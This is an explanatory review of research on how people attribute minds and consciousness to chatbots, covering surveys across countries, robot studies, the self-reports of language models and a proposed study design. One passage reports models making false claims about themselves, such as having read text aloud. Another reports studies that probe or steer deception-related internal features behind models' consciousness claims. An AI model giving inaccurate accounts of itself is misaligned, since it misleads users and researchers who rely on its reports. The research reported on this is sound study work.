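*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of a language model outside the United States and Britain. Between August and October 2024, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for at least four minutes in their own language. Two hundred were from the United States and 100 from each of the other countries, all drawn from panels intended to represent each nation. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, which the researchers had instructed to keep to everyday topics such as food and not to claim human characteristics.

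Afterwards, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious, 78% as empathetic and 90% as intelligent. In the American advice experiment from the same summer, the median rating of ChatGPT's consciousness was 6 out of 100. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted anyone who chose one of the top two points. Their participants had also just talked with the chatbot, and most lived outside the United States.

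Participants may also have taken "conscious" to mean little more than alert and responsive. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned how the conversation flowed, 22.5% mentioned the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People may agree that a chatbot is conscious when a survey asks, without having thought about it during the conversation.

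The countries fell into two groups. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average of 3.98, while those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave 3.29. In this sample, Japanese participants rated AI about as humanlike as Americans and Germans did. That result does not support the common argument, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also mention, that traditions attributing spirit to objects make Japanese people readier to see AI as humanlike.

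Some of the gap could come from how people use rating scales. If participants in one country tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question, their chatbot ratings will be higher too. Having everyone also rate a rock and a dog would help show this, but the study included no comparison entities. It also asked only one question about each attribute, so there is no way to test whether the questions worked the same way in each country.

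A second study randomly varied how humanlike the chatbot was for 2,400 people in six of the countries. The most humanlike version had a human name, an informal tone and a warmer manner. Across the six countries, people rated it about 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version, but not reliably more conscious. The effect on humanlikeness was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because each version had only about 100 people per country, and an effect can narrowly reach significance in one country and just miss it in another.

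### What do AI researchers think?

People who build and study AI might see it differently from everyone else. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions in May 2024. The researchers had published at leading AI venues in 2022. The public sample came from Prolific and matched the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

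The survey described subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. Some respondents then estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. Both groups also estimated the probability that no such system would ever exist.

| Median estimate | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
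| Exists already (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

These figures are the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expect AI to have subjective experience. The means for 2024, 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, were much higher than the medians because a minority gave high probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' overall timelines, but the public was significantly more inclined to think that AI will never have subjective experience.

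Other respondents named the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The public's median year for 90% was 2075, but members of the public asked for the probability by 2100 gave a median of only 60%. Respondents naming a year could not answer "never", which probably made their dates too early. At the high end of the scale, the question's format affected the answers more than whether the respondent was an AI researcher.

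The groups disagreed more about what subjective experience is needed for. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. Many members of the public might therefore take a new system's abilities as evidence of subjective experience, while most researchers might not. The public was also more cautious about policy. For example, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers.

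Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation ended up in the sample. The email said the survey was about AI but didn't mention subjective experience, so a special interest in consciousness can't explain why people opened it. They may still differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having more time or caring more about a $50 voucher. The sample may also include few people who have worked on frontier models, and machine learning experts aren't necessarily experts in consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying both frontier developers and consciousness specialists.

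### Age, use and a readiness to see minds

In the ten-country study, middle-aged people found GPT-4o more humanlike than younger or older people did. The published equation gives a coefficient of 0.058 for age and −0.0006 for age squared. If the researchers entered age in years without adjusting it, the ratings peak at about

age = 0.058 / (2 × 0.0006) ≈ 48

By the same equation, a 20-year-old would rate the chatbot about 0.5 points lower than a 48-year-old would, and a 70-year-old would rate it about 0.3 points lower than the 48-year-old. The gap between the two groups of countries was larger, about 0.7 points. One study of a single four-minute conversation is weak evidence for a general rule about age.

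Findings conflict on whether people who use AI more rate it differently. Colombatto and Fleming found more mind attribution among frequent ChatGPT users in 2023, and Ladak and colleagues found that people more familiar with AI systems gave higher moral ratings. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in humanlike ratings between heavy and light AI users. The studies measured different things, and "use" can mean anything from checking a recipe to confiding in an AI companion every night.

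A more basic influence may be how readily a person sees minds in anything at all. Psychologists measure this with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which asks how far animals, natural things and technology have mental qualities. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 500 US residents to a version with added questions about chatbots. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 10, were 6.25 for animals, 2.57 for chatbots, 2.36 for natural things other than animals and 1.86 for technology. In a study of ChatGPT, such a questionnaire would help to separate people who see something special in the chatbot from those who would say much the same about other things, such as the ocean. The researchers should leave the technology questions out of that comparison, because otherwise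 they would partly be predicting people's views of one machine from their views of others.

Wanting company also seems to matter. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 Prolific participants either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Before learning which task they would get, participants said how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company. Those with a stronger desire to connect later saw Replika as more humanlike. The same desire could lead people to download a companion app, so users might see chatbots as more humanlike than non-users do even if using the app didn't change their views.

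Although the study assigned participants at random, it does not establish whether use raises attribution. Each group rated only its own activity, so the researchers could not compare how the chatters and the word-game players saw Replika. Participants also had not rated the chatbot before they began. These limitations mattered less for the study's main purpose, which was to test effects on people's social lives (Guingrich and Graziano).

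There is better evidence that the kind of chatbot people use can change their beliefs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI tried to build a relationship with its users. Repeated exposure to the relationship-seeking version raised ratings of whether AI *seems* conscious by about 11 percentage points and ratings of whether it *is* conscious by about 5. After a single exposure, ratings of whether it *is* conscious changed by less than one point, which was not significant. Most participants still believed AI is not truly conscious. This helps explain why frequency of companion use might matter when frequency of ordinary chatbot use does not, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone who had never used AI started using an ordinary assistant.

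To find that out, researchers could recruit people who don't use chatbots and give a random half of them free access. Everyone would rate the same chatbot at the start and several months later. Some people would ignore the offer and others would start using a chatbot without it, but the researchers could allow for this. Suppose 60% of those with the offer become regular users, compared with 20% of the others, and their average final ratings are 14 and 12. The estimated effect on the people who became users because of the offer is

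(14 − 12) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 points

This calculation assumes that the offer affects ratings only by changing use. To test whether seeing more mind in chatbots changes how much people use them, researchers would need to randomize something other than the offer. They could show a random half of the participants a message that increases how much mind they see in chatbots, such as Chen and colleagues' companion video, then record how much each half uses chatbots over the following month.

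### Can a language model stand in for a participant?

Some researchers now ask language models to answer questionnaires as if they were people, which costs far less than recruiting a sample in ten countries. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, 2025) tested this in four studies with about 300 simulated participants each. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to impersonate a British person of a given age, gender and, in most of the studies, ethnicity, and compared its answers with real people's. None of the questionnaires was about mind perception.

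In three of the four studies, the simulated answers had the same factor structure as the human ones. But their spread and distribution differed markedly from those of the human answers. The researchers had averaged the responses to three differently worded prompts, which would itself narrow the spread. If the responses had a correlation of 0.5, for example, averaging would reduce the variance by a third.

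The simulated people were also poor matches for individuals. One study, on confidence with digital technology, paired each real participant with a simulated one of the same age and gender. Their scores on the same skills correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.35. Simulated confidence in communicating online correlated slightly more with real confidence in solving problems (0.35) than with real confidence in communicating (0.30). The model may have learned that some age groups are more confident with computers, but it had no way to predict what a particular 45-year-old is good at. For the same reason, a prompt that gives only age, gender and ethnicity can't reproduce differences in mind perception that come from loneliness or nightly use of a companion app. Cipriani and colleagues recommend simulated answers for early drafts of a questionnaire, not as a substitute for individual responses.

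Another problem is that, in judgements about consciousness, using several models adds much less variety than using several people. When Kang and Kim had nine models rate chatbot passages, almost every set of ratings resembled those of one small group of South Korean readers, whose pattern differed from the average reader's. When all the passages were in a single prompt, 261 of 269 sets still matched that group, compared with 13% of randomly generated patterns. The models also ranked ten film characters, including HAL 9000 and WALL-E, in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.85 between models. Kang and Kim did not ask the models to impersonate anyone. Doing so might make the answers more varied, but that would not make the differences match those between real people.

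A model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Companies train chatbots not to claim to be conscious, and Kim and colleagues found that this training is linked to how a model rates other things. When they altered three small models so that they claimed to be conscious, the models' ratings of animals, chatbots, technology and natural things all rose, while their ratings of humans hardly changed. A survey of simulated people could therefore show a sudden rise in concern for animals because a company had changed what its chatbot is allowed to say about itself.

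Before the change, the models rated chatbots 2.41 on average, close to the human average of 2.57. But they rated animals 4.04, far below the human average of 6.25, so they greatly understated the gap that people see between animals and chatbots. A researcher who checked only the chatbot ratings might wrongly conclude that the simulation worked. After the change, the models' ratings of animals at first moved closer to people's, but their ratings of chatbots rose well above people's.

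Researchers could adjust a model until its answers matched a human survey, but they would need the survey results to do so. A new AI system has no survey results yet, so researchers could not tell whether the adjusted model had predicted what people think of that system or repeated what the model's developer trained it to say about machines like itself.

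## Which findings about robots and early chatbots hold for modern language models?

People see more agency than feeling in language models, as they did in robots. The other main findings about robots apply less directly, partly because some concern faces and bodies, which a text system lacks. Modern chatbots also answer questions about their own minds, and a developer can change those answers without changing what the system can do.

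### What researchers knew in 2022

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) is a good record of the field before language models became widespread. It reviews 155 empirical studies from several disciplines and appeared in September 2022, nearly three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They found that researchers used many terms for seeing a mind in a robot but mostly meant the same thing by them. How much mind people saw depended on their age and motivation, among other things, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. People tended to attribute the least mind to computers, more to robots and the most to humans, although this pattern seemed to depend on whether the machine behaved socially. A chatbot is hard to place in that order because it is a computer program with no body but can hold a conversation better than most robots of the time.

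Thellman and colleagues also found conflicts between what people said about robots and what their nonverbal behaviour or brain activity suggested. Self-reports are also hard to compare with each other. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers for sound questionnaires about the minds of humanoid robots, kept only 11, and noted that the field had no standard scale. Different results for a chatbot and a robot may therefore come from differences in the questions. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* that it also remains unclear what people assume about the reality of a robot's mind when they say that it believes or wants something.

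| Finding about robots | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| People see more agency than experience | Yes |
| A humanlike body raises perceived experience | Open, and the evidence is mixed even for robots |
| Humanlike behaviour raises perceived agency | Partly |
| A social role raises perceived feeling | Probably, but it raises perceived thinking as well |
| Perceived experience goes with moral concern | As a correlation, but the cause is unclear |

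### More agency than feeling

In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) asked 151 people in London libraries and cafés to rate four robots from short written descriptions. When the descriptions gave no particular job, the robots averaged 65 out of 100 for cognition (self-control, analytical thinking and being rational) and 12 for emotion. In the advice experiment that Colombatto and colleagues published seven years later, ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Both the robots and ChatGPT scored much higher for thinking than for feeling, although the close match in the numbers is partly luck because the questions and samples differed.

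In the first video experiment in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted the 40 capacities into the body, heart and mind groups that Weisman and colleagues had found. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated language models an average of 4.68 for mind, 2.63 for heart and 1.66 for body. The heart score probably overstates how much emotion people saw, because the two highest-rated capacities in that group were doing computations and reasoning.

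When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o, participants still rated it higher on agency than on experience, but the gap looked smaller because most of them rated it both intelligent and empathetic. The size of the gap also depends on whether a study counts memory and communication as agency or asks only about goals and self-control, as Ladak and colleagues do.

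### Does a body make a machine seem to feel?

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, recruited 120 people at subway stations and in campus dining halls and showed each a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, with its wiring exposed. Kaspar's experience ratings were near the bottom of the 1-to-5 scale in both groups, averaging 1.71 when people could see its face and 1.30 when they could not. Its agency ratings hardly differed (1.87 and 2.00). The experimenters knew which video each person was watching, which could have influenced the answers.

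Later results are mixed. Saltik, Erdil and Urgen (2021), in *Mind perception and social robots*, compared a metallic robot with a humanlike one and found that appearance affected neither perceived agency nor perceived experience. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, a more humanlike appearance raised both, but perceived experience levelled off at medium human-likeness and perceived agency dipped for robots that looked about 75% human. In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm, and attributed more mind to the more humanlike opponents. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that how social an opponent seemed mattered at least as much.

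How a body would affect the mind people see in a language model is an open question. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, the AI systems with the highest and lowest scores for experience, a robot puppy and the Roomba, both have bodies. The systems differ in so many other ways that the ranking can't show what a body would add. A text system also isn't equivalent to a robot that looks very unlike a human, because users may imagine a face or a voice for it.

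If Macrine is right that people react to fluent conversation as a sign of a living being, language may prompt some of the same reactions as a body. She argues that masks, puppets and recorded voices weakened the link between conversation and living bodies but did not break it, because there was always a person behind them. She also cites research in which infants too young to talk treated unfamiliar, non-humanlike things as agents if they took turns as people do in conversation. But that research concerns agency, so it gives little reason to expect that text alone will make a system seem able to feel.

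The idea of a machine with feelings can still unnerve people when the machine has no body. In a second experiment by Gray and Wegner, 45 people read about a supercomputer. Those who read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions found it much more unnerving (3.27 out of 5) than those who read that it could plan and control itself (1.36). Gray and Wegner suggested that a chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving too. But some users seek out companion chatbots, so they evidently don't find them unnerving. The participants in 2012 were also reacting to a written claim that they had no reason to doubt and couldn't check.

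### What the machine does

In the videos by Saltik and colleagues, each robot performed four actions: handling an object, speaking, communicating without words and acting out a biological need. Participants saw more agency when the robots communicated or acted out a need than when they handled an object.

Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, varied the behaviour of a swaying robot made of gelatin and apple juice, with eyes drawn in edible ink. They showed 1,094 people two videos of it. In one, the robot answered in Japanese when a person came to it for advice. In the other, it responded to a hand and some toys with baby-like sounds. Participants rated the talking robot much higher for agency and the babbling one much higher for experience. The researchers had written the videos to produce this contrast, and showing everyone both probably made it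 larger. But the robot's body was the same in both videos, so its appearance can't explain the result.

This may help explain why people rate chatbots low on feeling. Chatbots use articulate language, which made the gelatin robot seem capable of thought and self-control, and a text chatbot can't whimper or babble.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour also affects the perceived agency of language models. For example, Jacobs and colleagues found that ratings rose after people read a chatbot's replies or talked to it. However, the robot studies mostly show that a machine seems more capable when it communicates than when it doesn't. All chatbots communicate, so this can't explain why people see more mind in one than in another. Differences in what chatbots write may explain it, as they partly did for many of the South Korean readers in Kang and colleagues' study.

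### What the machine is for

Wang and Krumhuber mainly tested whether a robot's job changes the mind people see in it. One group read that the robots could work as carers who keep lonely people company, and another that they could work in shops, guiding customers and answering questions. The carers averaged 26 for emotion, compared with 14 for the shop workers and 12 for robots with no stated job. Ratings of cognition did not differ reliably. Three further experiments, with 332 people in total, also found that a social purpose raised perceived emotion. In one of them, participants rated a robot with little economic value about nine points lower for cognition than a robot with no description, but rated its emotion about the same.

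In these experiments, social value affected perceived feeling and economic value affected perceived thinking. The companion video, however, raised ratings of language models' cognitive and emotional capacities by the same amount, and Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on ratings of body, heart and mind.

This may be because the video compared talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who cares about you, and a friend in conversation has to understand as well as feel. The robot descriptions gave less detail about the relationship. Every version also stated what the robots could do, which may have already determined how participants judged the robots' cognition.

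The survey by Ladak and colleagues gives some support to the idea that a social role matters, because Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher than ChatGPT for experience. But the two products also differ in ways other than their purpose, and those differences may explain the gap.

### Feeling and moral concern

In their last experiment, Wang and Krumhuber asked 110 people to imagine they could protect three of four robots from an electromagnetic shock. Participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot and how much pain and sadness they thought it would feel. Higher numbers mean more willingness or more feeling.

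| Description of the robot | Pain and sadness | Willingness to sacrifice it |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

The more feeling people saw in a robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it (a correlation of −0.33). But most of the protection seems to have come from usefulness. Participants thought the two robots with economic descriptions would suffer about equally, yet they were far less willing to sacrifice the valuable one. Perceived feeling may explain the smaller difference of 0.65 points between the two high-value robots, though people may also care more about companionship than about company profits.

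The link was weaker still for the gelatin robot. Guilt about eating it correlated at 0.19 with perceived experience and 0.14 with perceived agency, and the two correlations did not differ reliably. Shimoyama and colleagues suggest that disgust and the strangeness of the food may have interfered. Their participants also only imagined eating the robot.

For AI systems more generally, the link that Ladak and colleagues found between perceived experience and moral concern is also only a correlation. Experiments have not clearly shown that thinking a system can feel makes people care about it. In one of the Corion experiments, for example, describing the assistant as sentient had no reliable effect on how people thought they should treat AIs in general. The link is also hard to detect in studies of a single chatbot if nearly everyone rates its capacity for feeling close to zero, because the ratings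 then vary too little to predict much.

Usefulness could make results hard to interpret for language models too. Someone may object to deleting a chatbot because they think it would suffer, or because they depend on it for work.

### A system that adapts, remembers and works alone

The robot experiments showed everyone in a group the same behaviour on video, and they found that behaviour changes the mind people perceive. In ordinary use, a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on the user. Suppose one user asks for a spreadsheet formula and another asks whether the chatbot gets lonely. The second user reads more about feelings and may rate the chatbot higher for experience, but she may have asked because she already suspected that it had feelings. The mind people perceive can therefore also change a chatbot's behaviour, which makes a correlation between the two harder to interpret.

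Memory might make the effect of a social role larger in chatbots than the robot studies suggest. Viewers saw Kaspar for only 12 seconds, and the robot carers had a role only because the text described them that way. A chatbot that asks how last week's job interview went gives its user some evidence that it is a companion. Memory could also widen the gap between agency and experience, because many questionnaires ask about remembering. A user who knows that a chatbot stores past conversations may give it a high score just by describing the product accurately. Another user might take being remembered as a sign that the chatbot cares, which would narrow the gap.

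Some systems can now work through long tasks with little supervision. The older findings about behaviour come from brief actions, such as handling an object. A system that spends hours on a task, finds a mistake and tries another approach gives people much more direct evidence of planning. Language models' low rankings for agency in earlier surveys, including ChatGPT's position below the ant, may therefore not hold for these systems. Moral judgements could also change, because a system that acts alone can do more harm.

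Ladak and colleagues compared different products, and neither Colombatto and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues varied a system's memory or the length of its tasks. Their results therefore can't confirm or rule out these predictions.

### When a chatbot describes its own mind

In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered "Are you conscious?" with a clear no. According to *AI and Consciousness*, it replied that it can process information and crack jokes but has no feelings or inner life. Many other current systems give similar answers.

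This reply describes a system with some capacity for thought and none for feeling, which is much the same profile that people report in surveys. Some participants may therefore be repeating what a chatbot told them, though that can't be the whole explanation, because people in 2018 gave robots the same profile after reading only about what the robots could do. Still, the best-supported finding about language models could partly reflect what developers have trained them to write.

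Researchers should treat a model's statements about itself as part of the stimulus, like a robot's face or tone of voice, and not as independent evidence of whether the system has a mind. *AI and Consciousness* explains that models learn from human writing, which is full of reports of subjective experience, and that developers then usually train them to answer questions about consciousness in a safe and neutral way. Models also make claims about themselves that can't be true, such as having read a passage aloud to check its flow.

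The answers also depend on the model and the prompt. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, put about 50 questions to seven openly available models, such as whether they have subjective experiences. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers asked each question about the model itself, about language models in general and about humans. The models consistently said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not. In the Qwen family, larger models denied being conscious more confidently.

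Kaiser and Enderby then checked the denials against the models' internal activity. They trained classifiers on questions with known answers, including cases where a model had instructions to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. This let the classifiers distinguish what a model was about to output from what its activity indicated was true. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful, though these findings are preliminary. The instructions also told each model that it was a language model and could answer only "yes" or "no", so the results are weak evidence about longer answers in ordinary conversation.

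Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) got very different answers with another kind of prompt. They instructed seven commercial models to focus on their own ongoing processing, then asked about subjective experience, with 50 trials per condition. Six of the models claimed to have experiences in 66% to 100% of these trials. The same six did so in at most 2% of trials after each of three comparison prompts, including one that directly introduced the topic of consciousness. The seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, claimed to have experiences in every trial, even when asked with no lead-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, never did so without that instruction to focus on its processing.

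Berg and colleagues argue that these claims are not simple role-play. They found claims of consciousness in 96% of trials when they weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and in 16% when they strengthened the same features. This finding is hard to reconcile with the classifiers' results, and the two teams used different models and prompts, so what explains the claims remains unsettled.

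For mind perception, the dispute matters less than the fact that the same model can tell users either that it has experiences or that it doesn't. Users who ask directly will often get a denial, while those who have a long, reflective conversation may get a claim of experience. Berg and colleagues suggest that this may already be happening on a large scale. Two participants who rate the same chatbot may therefore have read opposite statements about its mind.

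Developers can change these statements through further training. Kim and colleagues did this with three small models, which then claimed to be conscious. Such text also seems to affect readers, since many of Kang and colleagues' participants saw more consciousness in passages where a chatbot reflected on itself. A new stock answer could therefore change how the public rates a system even if its abilities stayed the same.

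An invented example shows how large the change might be. Suppose a quarter of the public have asked a chatbot whether it is conscious, were told firmly that it is not, and rate its consciousness at 10 out of 100. Everyone else rates it at 14, so the overall average is 13. The company then trains the chatbot to answer that nobody knows, and the people who ask now rate it at 30. The average rises to 18. A researcher comparing surveys from before and after the change could easily attribute the increase to a more capable model.

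A chatbot that denies being conscious is still talking about itself, so the denial may lower people's ratings of its mind less than its developer expects. *AI and Consciousness* reports that Grok 4, while denying it was conscious, joked that "the people who sign my release notes" might one day become better liars. Some readers could attribute more of a mind to Grok 4 after that answer than after a plain no.

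### Does "AI" still mean the same thing?

Many surveys ask about "AI" without naming a system, so participants have to decide what to picture. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and another 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

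Pew Research Center had not asked this question before, but fewer people would probably have mentioned chatbots a few years ago. Pew reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and the share who had heard a lot about AI chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44%.

Average ratings of "AI" can change if people start to picture a different kind of machine, even when nobody has a new opinion of any machine. Suppose people who picture a humanoid robot rate AI's capacity for feeling at 20 out of 100, and people who picture a chatbot rate it at 10. If the share who picture the chatbot rises from 20% to 80% over ten years, the average rating falls from 18 to 12, and people would seem to have become more sceptical. This is a risk for long-running surveys such as AIMS, whose questions cover robots and AIs in general.

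A survey question about "sentient AI" may remind people of films, so what they picture may differ from what first comes to mind when they hear "AI". Pew's category for robots and science fiction also includes answers that mention different kinds of machines, from "The Terminator", whose machine has a human body, to "2001: A Space Odyssey", whose talking computer is closer to a chatbot. In the same survey, 51% of adults don't use chatbots, so some of those who now think of one when they hear "AI" may know it only from the news or from other people's accounts.

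## What would a sound study of current frontier models need?

If researchers show participants text that a particular model wrote, they don't have to guess what participants picture when they hear "AI". With about 2,100 participants, five models and 875 conversations, a team could measure how much thinking and feeling US adults see in today's leading models, and how much the answer depends on the company's name. Other researchers have already used most parts of this design, though seldom together.

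### Five models and six fixed comparisons

The five models would come from five developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Ladak and colleagues included only one general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT. At least one model should be *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the team can keep a working copy.

The team should write down a rule for selecting models before choosing any. The rule could be to take the most capable model that each developer offers to the public on the study's first day. This prevents researchers from trying ten models and keeping the five with the most striking replies.

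Participants would also rate a rock, a hard drive, an ant, a dog, a newborn baby and an adult human. These comparisons mark both ends of the scale and help to separate feeling from planning. Each needs several short descriptions, perhaps four, so that the ant's rating, for example, doesn't depend on whether a single description mentions building nests.

### Who sees the brand?

Most participants read one conversation from each of the five models, in random order, and rate each model right after reading its conversation. All participants also rate three of the six comparison entities, chosen at random. The team randomly assigns participants to four groups of 525.

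| Group | Rates the models beforehand | Reads | Rates the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | Conversations with "System A" to "System E" | Yes |
| Named | No | The same conversations, with each product and model named | Yes |
| Named, rated twice | Yes, by name | The same named conversations | Yes |
| Control, rated twice | Yes, by name | Articles about gardening | Yes |

If one model averages 15 out of 100 for feeling in the hidden group and 21 in the named group, the extra six points come from the name and what people associate with it, because both groups read the same text. To measure the effect of reading the conversations, the team subtracts the control group's change from the change in the other group that rates twice. The team also compares that other group's final ratings with the named group's to see whether answering the questions once affects later answers.

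Hiding a brand takes more than removing a label, because replies may include the model's name or its developer's. The team has to replace these names with neutral words in both the hidden and named versions. Some participants may still recognise a chatbot's style. Asking participants in the hidden-brand group to guess each product at the end would show how often this happens.

### Why one conversation can't represent a model

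If 1,000 people read the same conversation with a chatbot, researchers learn much more about that conversation than about the chatbot. The ratings might have changed if the user had asked about something else or the model had replied differently to the same question. Using many examples of the thing under study is called *stimulus sampling*. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that without it, a study's results may not generalize, and the study may not even measure what it claims to. For example, if a study compares two models using one conversation from each, and only one conversation contains a good joke, a difference in ratings may be due to the joke rather than the models.

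Suppose that conversations with the same model differ in their average ratings with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the team uses k conversations from each of two models, the difference between the models has a standard error, from this source alone, of

√(2 × 8² / k)

The table shows the result, along with the best possible chance that a conventional test would detect a true difference of 5 points. These chances assume an unlimited number of readers.

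| Conversations per model | Standard error | Best chance of detecting 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 points | 7% |
| 4 | 5.7 points | 14% |
| 32 | 2.0 points | 71% |
| 175 | 0.9 points | Over 99% |

With four conversations per model, the team would usually miss the difference even if a million people took part. It would need at least 54 conversations per model to have a 90% chance of detecting it. The 8-point figure is an assumption, and a pilot study should replace it with an estimate.

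*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is a useful example of repeated sampling. The study gave each of 25 language models, from 17 developers, 20 everyday prompts five times, which produced 2,500 replies. It measured something like personality, such as how cautious, bold or wordy the replies were, and did not ask whether anyone saw a mind behind them. A study of mind perception could collect replies in the same way.

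The human ratings in that study also show how many readers such work needs. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies, so a typical model's score rested on about 37 ratings. The reliability of these scores was between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the trait. To reach a reliability of 0.80, researchers would have to multiply the number of ratings by

0.80 × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − 0.80))

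where r is the current reliability. This works out at roughly 90 ratings per model for the most reliable trait and 330 for the least reliable, if the new ratings are like the old ones. Having language models do the extra rating would be cheaper, but Contreras gives a reason for caution. The language models' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the reply, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

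For this design, the team could write 35 short scripts of user messages on subjects that people bring to chatbots, such as a recipe, a work email or a quarrel with a sister. Running each script five times with each of the five models would give 175 conversations per model and 875 in total. Nine people would read each conversation, three from each group of readers. Five runs of one script would be more alike than five unrelated conversations. However, every model would receive the same scripts, so a topic that raises all five models' ratings equally wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

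Only one or two scripts should ask the model about itself, since developers can train it to give particular answers to such questions. Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with how people rated their replies (an average of 0.09). Asking a model a few questions about its own nature is therefore a poor substitute for sampling its ordinary writing.

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a proposal to choose stimuli for *internal validity* rather than to represent a wider population. Internal validity means that the difference under study, and nothing else, causes the result. Choosing stimuli this way is better for testing a single feature of a reply, such as a sentence of self-reflection. But a claim about how people see a whole model covers its conversations in general, so a study making that claim has to sample those conversations.

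To avoid tiring people, a study could ask each person to read five conversations, spread across the sample, instead of all 175. Simulations cited in *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* suggest that researchers may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller effects, but according to the paper, rating that many can tire people and make their answers less valid.

### What to record about each model

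A study that says only that it used "ChatGPT" doesn't give enough information for anyone to repeat it. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that the name can refer to several models, each with its own versions. The same version may also behave differently in an app than through an *API*, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model, because the app may add hidden instructions or safety filters.

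The GUIDE-LLM checklist has 14 items. A panel of 68 researchers scored the draft, and a panel of 80 then voted on each item. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to stay. The table applies the most relevant items to this study.

| What to record | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | claude-opus-4-5-20251101, with the dates of every run | Two teams test different models under one name |
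| Access | API, with a new conversation for each script | Hidden instructions in an app change the replies |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that there was none | The model sounds warm because someone told it to |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning effort, number of runs | Longer or more varied replies look like a trait of the model |
| Memory | Off | Text from one conversation influences the next |
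| Tools | Web search and other tools off | One model seems more knowledgeable because it can look things up |
| Logs | Every message, including failed runs and edits | Nobody can check what participants read |

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much replies vary between runs. Researchers can't change it on some models, including GPT-5, as Feuerriegel and colleagues note. When they can't, they should report that they used the default.

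The GUIDE-LLM template makes conversation transcripts optional because they didn't win enough votes. But they are essential for a study of mind perception, because they are what participants judged. Publishing only the prompts leaves out the model's replies. Other fields have stricter rules about versions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers always to report the model's name and version and the date of the study.

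### Questions for an ant and a chatbot

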